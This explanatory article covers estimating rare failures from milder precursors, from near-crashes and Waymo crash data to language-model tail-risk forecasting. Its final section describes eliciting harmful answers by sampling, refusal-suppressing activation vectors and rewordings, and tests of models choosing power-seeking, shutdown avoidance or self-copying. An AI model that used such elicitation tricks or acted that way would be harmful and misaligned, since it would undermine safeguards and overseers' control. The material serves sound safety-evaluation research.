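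Guo and colleagues did not see the difference as an obstacle, because they wanted to identify risk factors such as drowsiness and regarded the driver's reaction as part of the outcome. Near-crashes are useful for that purpose, but including them always made a risk factor look less dangerous than crashes alone did. A likely reason is that drowsiness and distraction keep drivers from reacting, which turns events that would have been near-crashes into crashes.

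The difference matters more for extrapolation. Jonasson and Rootzén (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, used extreme value theory to test whether near-crashes and crashes in the same study could be treated as the same kind of event. They found a "severe discrepancy" for cars that ran into, or nearly ran into, the vehicle ahead. According to the 2013 talk, 29 of the 384 near-crashes of this kind had a radar signal clear enough to find the lowest TTC. The tail fitted to those 29 implied about 0.1 crashes, but 14 had occurred.

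The talk gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.09 for the expected number, which seems much too narrow for a tail fitted to 29 events. With the same location and scale, a shape of 0.1 instead of the fitted −0.1 would imply about four crashes. That is still well short of 14, so uncertainty about the shape probably does not explain the whole gap.

All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all the near-crashes with a usable TTC happened at higher speeds. More data on high-speed emergencies would not show how often drivers roll into the car in front at a red light. Jonasson and Rootzén concluded that these crashes had little relevance for improving road safety. If so, the study shows that the near-crashes could not predict minor bumps, but it had too few serious crashes at speed to check whether the near-crashes could predict those.

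*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, also from Virginia Tech, supports using near-crashes of high and moderate severity to study crash risk. It compared the characteristics and contributing factors of crashes and near-crashes, which is a weaker test than predicting the number of crashes.

### Drivers who never brake

The main objection to this method, which the table of reactions illustrates, is that the tail of near-collisions mostly reflects how late attentive drivers brake, while many crashes involve a driver who did not brake at all. Drivers who see a danger brake, and their braking determines how low the TTC goes. In the 100-Car conflicts with a vehicle ahead, even a perfect extrapolation from drivers who reacted would have predicted about five of the 14 crashes, and the other nine belong in the bypass term.

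*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) raises the related objection that many encounters with a time-to-collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds end safely and that assumptions about the shape of the tail are hard to verify. It considers measures like TTC reliable for ranking the severity of encounters but not for estimating absolute risk.

Part of the problem is that TTC takes no account of how hard it would be to avoid the crash. Suppose one car is two metres from the car ahead and closing at 2 metres per second, and another is 30 metres away and closing at 20. Their TTCs are 1 second and 1.5 seconds, so the first looks more dangerous. But the deceleration needed to avoid a crash, if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, is

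(closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap),

which is 1 metre per second squared for the first car and 6.7 for the second. The first driver needs only a touch on the brake, while the second needs an emergency stop. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at intersections, notes that TTC can raise a false alarm when a driver is already braking, and that required deceleration captures the need for evasive action more directly.

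Both measures miss a driver who is following too closely at a steady speed. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 10 metres apart, have an infinite TTC because the gap is not closing. If the car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind takes a second to brake equally hard, they collide about two seconds after the front car starts to brake. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure that covers such cases by calculating what would happen if the vehicle ahead braked.

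Another option is to count a crash from the moment a collision becomes inevitable. For example, no driver could stop a car that is five metres from a wall and approaching it at 20 metres per second. *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson) found that a measure based on this moment gave more robust estimates than one based on the collision itself. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson) found that the choice of measure significantly changed the conclusions drawn from the same data.

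A model can also use several measures at once. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* fits a joint distribution to two measures of overtaking, one for the risk of a head-on collision and one for the risk of a rear-end collision. A driver who cuts in early to avoid an oncoming vehicle may come too close to the one just passed.

Jonasson and colleagues tested whether drivers' behaviour was more extreme in more severe near-crashes, measuring severity by time to collision (TTC). They found no link for speed or for time spent looking away from the road in a three-second window. The only possible exception was the length of the glance away that overlapped with the start of the danger, but they had only about 25 near-crashes with usable video. If the severity of a near-crash is so weakly related to inattention, extrapolating from it is unlikely to predict the crashes that inattention causes.

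A more direct approach is to model inattention and evasive action. Suppose vehicles ahead brake sharply 1,000 times, the driver behind is looking away in 10% of cases, and 5% of those glances last too long for the driver to stop. That gives five crashes, all involving drivers who would never have appeared among the near-crashes. Data on glances can come from ordinary driving. Jonasson and colleagues describe how to estimate the tail of the distribution of glance lengths from 19,616 six-second clips, of which 4,582 included a glance away from the road.

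This is another event tree, and it again assumes that the events are independent. If drivers look away mostly when the road ahead seems clear, the 10% is too high. If a phone call makes them follow too closely and also look away for longer, multiplying the two averages underestimates the number of crashes.

### Larger samples and automated cars

Some later tests have used much more data than eight hours of film. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the method to a field test of 250,000 kilometres without a collision. Their estimates were reasonable when compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. This is encouraging, though TTC is easiest to define for rear-end collisions.

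Self-driving cars now provide detailed records of the traffic around them. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review, describes how Anis and colleagues estimated crash risk from these records on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated TTC in two dimensions, which covers vehicles meeting at an angle as well as those in the same lane, and used a hierarchical Bayesian model to pool information about the tail across roads. A follow-up, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), extended the method to whole corridors and added near misses with roadside objects. These models are hard to check because they estimate risk over short periods, almost all of which will pass without a crash whether the estimate is right or ten times too high.

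Random measurement errors can raise the estimated crash risk. Encounters with a one-second margin are much more common than those with a half-second margin, so errors make more safe encounters look dangerous than dangerous ones look safe. *Shape without scale* (2026) finds that errors in the vehicles' positions tend to bias the estimate upwards by making encounters look closer than they were. It also proves that near-miss data of this kind can identify the shape of the tail near contact, but not its scale without outside information. A count of real crashes would presumably provide that information, but the method was appealing because it did not need one.

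Carmakers want to use the method to approve automated cars without first driving them hundreds of millions of miles. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies it to field data from Volvo, using the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available. At a value of one, the car can only just stop in time. The measure works well for an automated car that detects obstacles late, because late detection leads to hard braking, which produces many high values. But a car that fails to recognise an obstacle at all will not brake, so its hard-braking data are of little use for estimating how often such failures will happen.

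## What do disengagements and minor crashes show about deaths caused by self-driving cars?

When a self-driving car fails to recognise an obstacle during testing, the person in the driver's seat is supposed to take over. A disengagement is any occasion on which a human takes control from the self-driving system or the system hands it over. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, and for years California published each company's total, so people used them to guess whose cars were closest to being safe. A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat has no such takeovers, but its minor crashes are also precursors. To estimate deaths from either disengagements or minor crashes, an analyst needs to know how many deaths to expect for each one.

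### What a disengagement count measures

Under California's old rules, companies testing self-driving cars with a human driver had to report their mileage each year. They also had to report every disengagement in which the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over immediately. Each company decided for itself which takeovers safety had required. One might report nearly all of them, while another might leave out a takeover if its engineers later decided that the car would have driven safely without it.

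For 2019, Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, Waymo one per 13,219, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, one per 12,221. Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles, which gives a 95% interval of about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so its true rate could have been much better or much worse than Waymo's. A year earlier, Baidu had reported one per 206 miles. Software rarely becomes 88 times better in a year, so it seems more likely that Baidu had changed its routes or what it counted as a disengagement. Routes also differed between companies. Cruise tested mainly on the crowded streets of San Francisco, where any car would need more help than in a quiet suburb.

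The count also depends on the test driver. Suppose two companies test identical software that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. In 10,000 miles, the first company's driver catches all ten mistakes and takes over another 30 times to be safe, which gives 250 miles per disengagement. The second company's driver pays less attention, catches five mistakes and never takes over needlessly, which gives 2,000. The second company looks eight times better, although its driver let five dangerous mistakes pass.

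*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds of error in disengagement counts. Drivers sometimes take over only because the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger that causes no harm only by luck. Better software can make the second problem worse, because a driver who trusts the car watches the road less closely. The disengagement rate can then fall partly because drivers are missing more dangers. Judging companies by this rate also gives them a reason to reduce takeovers rather than make their cars safer.

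Following one company's disengagements over time avoids some of the problems of comparing companies. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) fitted software reliability growth models, which estimate how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix them, to 51 months of Waymo's reports. The forecasts were useful for planning tests, especially after the researchers corrected them for past errors. But the 2020 paper argues against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe, because an update can make the car worse even when failures have been getting rarer. If the latest update made the car ten times worse, the forecast would stay the same until new failures occurred.

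### What California requires now

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has stopped asking for disengagement reports under new rules, which it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old reports included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

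Under the DMV's rules, companies that test with a driver must now report a takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. For driverless cars, companies must report immobilisations, in which a car gets stuck and needs a person to move it. The law firm Covington (2026) also lists collisions among the required reports, and the DMV will collect mileage. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

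The new definition should remove many needless takeovers from the count, but it may remove some important ones too. For example, a test driver might have to brake because the software misreads a road worker's hand signal, even though every sensor and computer in the car works. Whether this counts depends on how companies interpret "malfunction", and the companies asked for the new measure. The count still depends on the test driver noticing the danger.

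### Replaying a takeover without the human

A disengagement is more informative if an analyst can estimate what would have happened without it. Extreme value theory needs data from many encounters, but an analyst can replay a single disengagement in simulation to estimate q, the probability that the situation would have escalated.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 metres per second when another car pulls out and stops across its lane, 25 metres ahead. The test driver brakes at once and stops in time. Engineers then run the software on the recorded sensor data and find that it would have started braking one second later, at 6 metres per second squared. The car would have used up 15 metres before braking, leaving 10, so it would have hit the other car at

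√(15² − 2 × 6 × 10) ≈ 10 metres per second,

or about 23 miles an hour. If the software had reacted after 0.4 seconds, the car would have stopped just short.

The other driver is harder to simulate. In reality that driver saw the test car brake and had no reason to move. If the test car had kept coming, the other driver would have had about 1.8 seconds to accelerate out of the way, and might have done so. If the analyst thinks the driver would escape half the time, the chance of a collision is 50%. The analyst then uses an injury-risk model to estimate how likely a crash at that speed is to kill someone. If the model gives 1 in 200, q for a death is half that, or 1 in 400.

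Waymo published the best-known example of this method in 2020, in a report by Schwall and colleagues. It covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a test driver. There were 18 contacts with other road users or objects, and Waymo estimated from simulations that another 29 would have occurred if the test drivers had not taken over. In eight of these 47 contacts, an airbag went off or probably would have. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the simulations modelled how other road users might have responded as well as where the Waymo would have gone, and that the result depends on the model.

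A small error in the modelled drivers can greatly change the number of simulated crashes. If the simulated drivers avoid 80% of collisions but real ones would avoid only 60%, the simulation finds half as many crashes as it should. Waymo's later record allows a rough check. Eight airbag crashes in 6.1 million miles is 1.3 per million, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.6. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 per million, and Waymo gives the rate for human drivers there as 1.32. So the replays made the 2019 software look about as safe as human drivers, but the driverless cars have had less than a quarter as many airbag crashes per mile. The software probably improved, and the routes changed as the service grew, but the simulated drivers may also have been too slow to get out of the way.

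Salako and Muhammad give another reason to replay takeovers. They study a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving system. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, that does not show that braking was necessary. They find that a log that records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the analyst tries to be cautious. A plain count of disengagements has a similar problem. Replaying the takeovers cannot fully solve it, because a danger that nobody noticed produced no takeover to replay.

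### From a scratch to a serious injury

Once cars operate without a human driver, analysts can count crashes directly. The outcomes, in order of increasing severity, are any contact, crashes that people would normally report to the police, injuries, airbag deployments, serious injuries and deaths.

The most minor crashes are the least useful evidence, because self-driving companies have to report even tiny knocks to the US road safety regulator, while human drivers fail to report about 60% of crashes that only damage property. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads and judged that only 22% would normally have led to a police report, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless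 cars crash less often than people*.

The resulting study, *Rise of the machines* by Eric Teoh and colleagues, is the main independent comparison and covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. The latest peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table combines the IIHS result with Waymo's latest figures.

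| Outcome | Miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 50 million | 203 | 64 | 68% (60–76%) |
| Any reported injury | 271.3 million | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts in the last three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rates. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injuries would be about 74% instead of 82%.

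The independent study supports the evidence from crashes of intermediate severity. It found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had two or three such crashes.

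### Can the reduction be carried up to deaths?

The simplest extrapolation assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion as injuries. There are good reasons to expect them to fall at least that much, since the reduction so far has been greater for more serious crashes. Waymo has recorded three serious-injury crashes. If these had fallen by only 82%, as injury crashes did overall, about ten would have been expected, and the chance of three or fewer would have been less than 1%. A few may be missing from the count, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. A study by Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, and the figure is 82% after nearly 40 times as many miles, in more cities and with newer software.

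Waymo's cars could also plausibly reduce road deaths because they are designed to keep to the speed limit and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. Speeding, drunkenness and distraction are leading causes of these deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software in simulation. The software avoided every crash that its car would otherwise have started and 82% of those that someone else started. But the original crashes all resulted from human driving, so the simulation could not include a kind of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

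Deaths may fall by a smaller share than crashes overall, mainly because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, and the types that remain may be deadlier. In Waymo's data, there were no airbag crashes without another vehicle involved, against 54 expected, and 12 at intersections, against 241 expected. There were nine head-on crashes against 13 expected, a difference that could easily be chance.

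Suppose one head-on airbag crash in 50 kills someone, compared with one in 500 of every other type. These invented ratios, applied to Waymo's counts, imply a 71% reduction in deaths, although the number of crashes fell by 81%. If single-vehicle crashes had the 1-in-50 death rate instead, the implied reduction would be 91%. The extrapolation therefore needs a separate q for each type of crash, and there is little data on the rarer types.

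Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes across all American self-driving companies, using a language model to sort the written reports. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path were underrepresented among driverless crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit the other vehicle about one-eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. Jang based the rear-end result on the reports' coded fields because the companies' descriptions can be misleading. The language model, working from the text, recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle.

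A self-driving car that rarely hits other vehicles can still be hit by them. The IIHS study found that Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than human drivers' rate, but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower. In one federal report from June 2026, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver was seriously injured. Better software in the Waymo would have done little to prevent this. If such crashes cause a large share of the remaining deaths, they limit how far the total can fall.

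Empty seats also lower the injury figures. About half of driverless crashes happen with no passenger in the car. Among comparable crashes, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car was carrying someone, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty seats would also prevent some deaths, but fewer if the cars carried more passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

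An analyst can use an injury-risk model to estimate how likely each crash was to kill someone, given the change in speed and who was involved, then add up these probabilities to get an expected number of fatal crashes. As with reactor precursors, a few severe events are likely to account for most of the total, so its accuracy depends mainly on the model's estimates for fast crashes.

None of these methods covers dangers that have not yet caused a crash. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A car that enters a closed road without hitting anything is not counted as a crash, but the same mistake could kill a road worker. The IIHS study also left out freeways, because Waymo did not use them at the time, and Waymo's own comparison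 covers only surface streets. Crashes at freeway speeds could have a much higher q.

### What the deaths so far can show

At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of the 275 million miles that they calculated it would need.

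But people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another of the stopped vehicles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. If that crash is among the three in the table's last row, then between one and three of them were fatal. One fatal crash would give a rate of 0.37 per 100 million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 2.1. Three would give 1.1, with an interval of 0.2 to 3.2. The national rate is inside both intervals, so we cannot tell from fatal crashes alone whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

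The comparison is also rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Waymo's figures include any serious crash in which one of its cars made contact, whoever was at fault. In August 2026, after the period these figures cover, a Waymo was involved in a fatal crash that it did not start. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into the Waymo, which was in the opposite lane.

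If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, about 435 million miles with a single death would be enough to show that it is lower. Telling an 80% reduction from a 50% reduction would take more than two billion miles. For some time, therefore, most of the evidence will have to come from less severe events.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to combine road miles with other evidence. In their 2020 paper they apply conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier. Here θ is the analyst's prior confidence that the car's death rate is no higher than an ambitious target, ε. The number of death-free miles needed to reach confidence c that the rate is below p is then about

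ln[c(1 − θ)/((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − ε).

In this calculation, p is the death rate for human drivers and the target, ε, is one hundredth of it. An analyst who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the target needs 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, an analyst who was already 95% confident would need no miles. Evidence from minor crashes could help to justify the starting confidence, θ, but only as far as the analyst trusts the link between minor crashes and deaths.

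With θ at 90%, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues allow the true rate to be as low as one death per million billion miles, so even one death is very strong evidence that the car is not nearly perfect. That limit seems too low when the count includes deaths that other drivers cause. If no car could do better than one death per 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 500 million miles.

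The miles must also apply to the car now on the road. Waymo pools its results across software versions because each version alone has too few miles. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much such pooling depends on confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. If the analyst is certain of this, all the old miles count, and 69 million death-free miles in the old version are enough. At 99% certainty, the new version must drive another 19 million death-free miles. At 80%, it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the analyst's confidence in the target applied only to the old version. The same calculation applies when a company moves an unchanged car to a new city.

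Minor crashes are most useful for checking updates. In its first 10 million miles, a new version that was only as safe as human drivers would be expected to have about 38 injury crashes instead of seven, so Waymo would notice quickly, even though the version would have about a 90% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. But if the update left ordinary driving unchanged and introduced a rare but usually fatal mistake, Waymo would have no warning from the injury count, which would stay close to seven.

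## Can rare failures of language models be estimated from milder behaviour?

An analyst can send a language model the same query as often as they like, always from the same starting point, and the answers will vary because the model chooses its words partly at random. The share of harmful answers is an estimate of the escalation probability, q, for that query. Analysts can't do this with a self-driving car, because they can't repeatedly return it to the same moment in traffic to see how often it would crash. In nuclear power, they get q from a model of the plant rather than from the plant itself.

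Testing a model repeatedly reveals failures that a single test misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the figures were 1% and 27%.

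An analyst can also calculate the probability of an answer that never appears. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose a model would begin a particular harmful answer one time in 10,000 and then choose each of the next ten tokens with probability one half. The whole answer has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million, and calculating this takes one run of the model over the text.

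Every query therefore has a continuous measure of how close it came to failure, like time to collision for cars. A query with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful answer is closer to failure than one with a 1 in a billion chance, even though the model will almost certainly refuse both.

### From 1,000 queries to 10 million

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small test to forecast failures in a large deployment. They measured each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the query produces a given behaviour. Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest p. The highest p rises as the number of queries grows, and they forecast how fast it rises.

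Most elicitation probabilities are tiny, so Jones and colleagues first spread them out by converting each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a. This is the extreme value formula from the section on near-collisions with the shape parameter set to zero. Every tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount, which means that it multiplies −ln p by the same fraction.

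Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and every answer is harmless. The most dangerous query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the tenth most dangerous has 10⁻⁹. So about one query in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 100 reaches 10⁻⁹. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore shrinks the size of the most dangerous query's exponent from 9 to 6, or by a third. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value.

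| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1.8 | 1 in 60 |
| 10 million | 1.2 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast probabilities for all 10 million queries add up to about 1.3 expected harmful answers, with a 74% chance of at least one. The worst query adds little to the total, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the queries ranked between 10th and 1,000th, because there are so many of them. The rule of three, applied to 1,000 harmless answers, would have given an upper limit of 30,000 harmful answers in 10 million.

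However, the forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the most dangerous test query had a probability of 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁶, the same calculation would give 1 in 365 for the worst of 10 million queries, and with 10⁻⁵ it would give 1 in 3. Fitting ten scores instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but ten is still a small sample.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents, they had a model write 100,000 queries designed to extract a specific piece of information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against the results on up to 90,000 others. They also wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and measured how often each led the model to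 choose the misaligned option in two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table shows the factor by which a typical forecast was wrong, calculated from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
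| Highest chance of one specific harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a harmful keyword | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance that the harmful sentence appears at all | 19 | 330 |
| Highest chance of choosing the misaligned option | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to the misaligned option | 11 | 12,500 |

The line is clearly better than the bell curve, which is fitted mostly to ordinary queries. But its average error, a factor of 47, is large, and individual errors varied widely. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of at least about 2,500. The errors were smaller with larger test sets. With 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

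The forecasts were most accurate where the behaviour was already fairly common. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers per query and counted those that contained the key information, however the model phrased it. Their forecasts for the worst deployment query were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, compared with about three for simply assuming that it would be no worse than the worst test query. Counting answers this way is more realistic than measuring the probability of one fixed sentence, which misses other wordings of the same information, but it cannot detect probabilities much below 1 in 500.

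The method also erred on the safe side more often than the bell curve did. For the harmful sentences, it underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In all these tests, the test and deployment queries came from the same source. None of the tests extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, whereas the worked example extrapolates by a factor of 10,000.

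### When the highest scores do not follow the line

The method assumes that the tail is straight and that the test set contains the kinds of query that will lead to the worst outcomes. Schwarzer and Niekum examined both assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that the test set lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low.

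Suppose that in the worked example one query in 100,000 uses a trick that nearly always works, which in the terms used for reactors is a bypass route. A test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such query, in which case the line would look the same. But the 10 million deployment queries would contain about 100 of them, so the model would give about 100 harmful answers instead of 1.3.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. They measured risk as the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, by factors of 5 to 246 at each model's worst deployment size. Larger models were not consistently easier to forecast. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used, so some of the error may come from the small sample. But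 using more prompts did not reliably fix the problem. For a similar score on one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000.

One proposal is to train the model so that its tail becomes easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. This can go wrong, as training against any measure can. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models that were checked replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept normal replies and cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

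### Making the rare answer common

Importance sampling can also be used to estimate the small probability directly. The analyst samples from an altered system in which the failure is common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the alteration. If the real model gives an answer x with probability P(x) and an unsafe version gives it with probability U(x), each harmful answer counts as P(x)/U(x) instead of 1.

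For example, suppose the real model gives a harmful answer one time in 100,000 and the unsafe version gives it one time in five. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. In 1,000 samples from the unsafe version, about 200 will be harmful, and 200 × 0.00005 ÷ 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. It would take about 20 million samples from the real model to get 200 harmful answers.

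Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They then reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A test set therefore has to match how users phrase their requests as well as what they ask for.

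They also accurately forecast the worst case on unseen queries. But this was an easy test, because they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random. Nearly every request would have had rewordings in both sets, and the unseen set was only a little more than twice as large as the test set.

Importance sampling fails if the unsafe version misses some of the ways the real model fails. Suppose the real model reaches a harmful answer by one route with probability 0.00001 and by another with probability 0.00009. The unsafe version takes the first route 20% of the time but the second only once in 10 million samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost always include only the first route and give an estimate ten times too low. About once in 10,000 runs, it will also include the second route, which has a weight of 900, and the estimate will jump to 0.9. The estimates are correct on average over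 many runs, although each one is wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

The post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that blends a model with one that fails often, measures the failure rate at several blends, and extrapolates back to the original model. A reader objected that blending might make one insult more common but not another, in which case the extrapolation would miss the second. The reduction in rollouts of up to 30 times is for ranking cases by risk, which is easier than estimating their failure rates accurately.

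### Estimating without finding a failure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wanted a method that would work even if nobody could find an input that causes the failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough to rule out catastrophic behaviour.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared such a method with importance sampling. They used three very small models that always output their most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. Each method estimated how often a random input would produce a particular token, for tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true values, they ran each model on about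 4.3 billion random inputs, enough for the rarest tokens to appear about four times each.

Their two importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, then weighted the results to correct for this. The alternative, activation extrapolation, works without finding such an input. In its main version, the analyst records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, one of which points towards the token. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the analyst counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, like the two backup generators in the reactor example.

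Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation. A simpler form of extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, was barely more accurate than guessing the same number every time. Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it is sometimes practically impossible to find an input that gives a particular output. For example, if a model scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, searching for such an input won't work, but the probability of the output is easy to estimate because all outputs are about equally likely.

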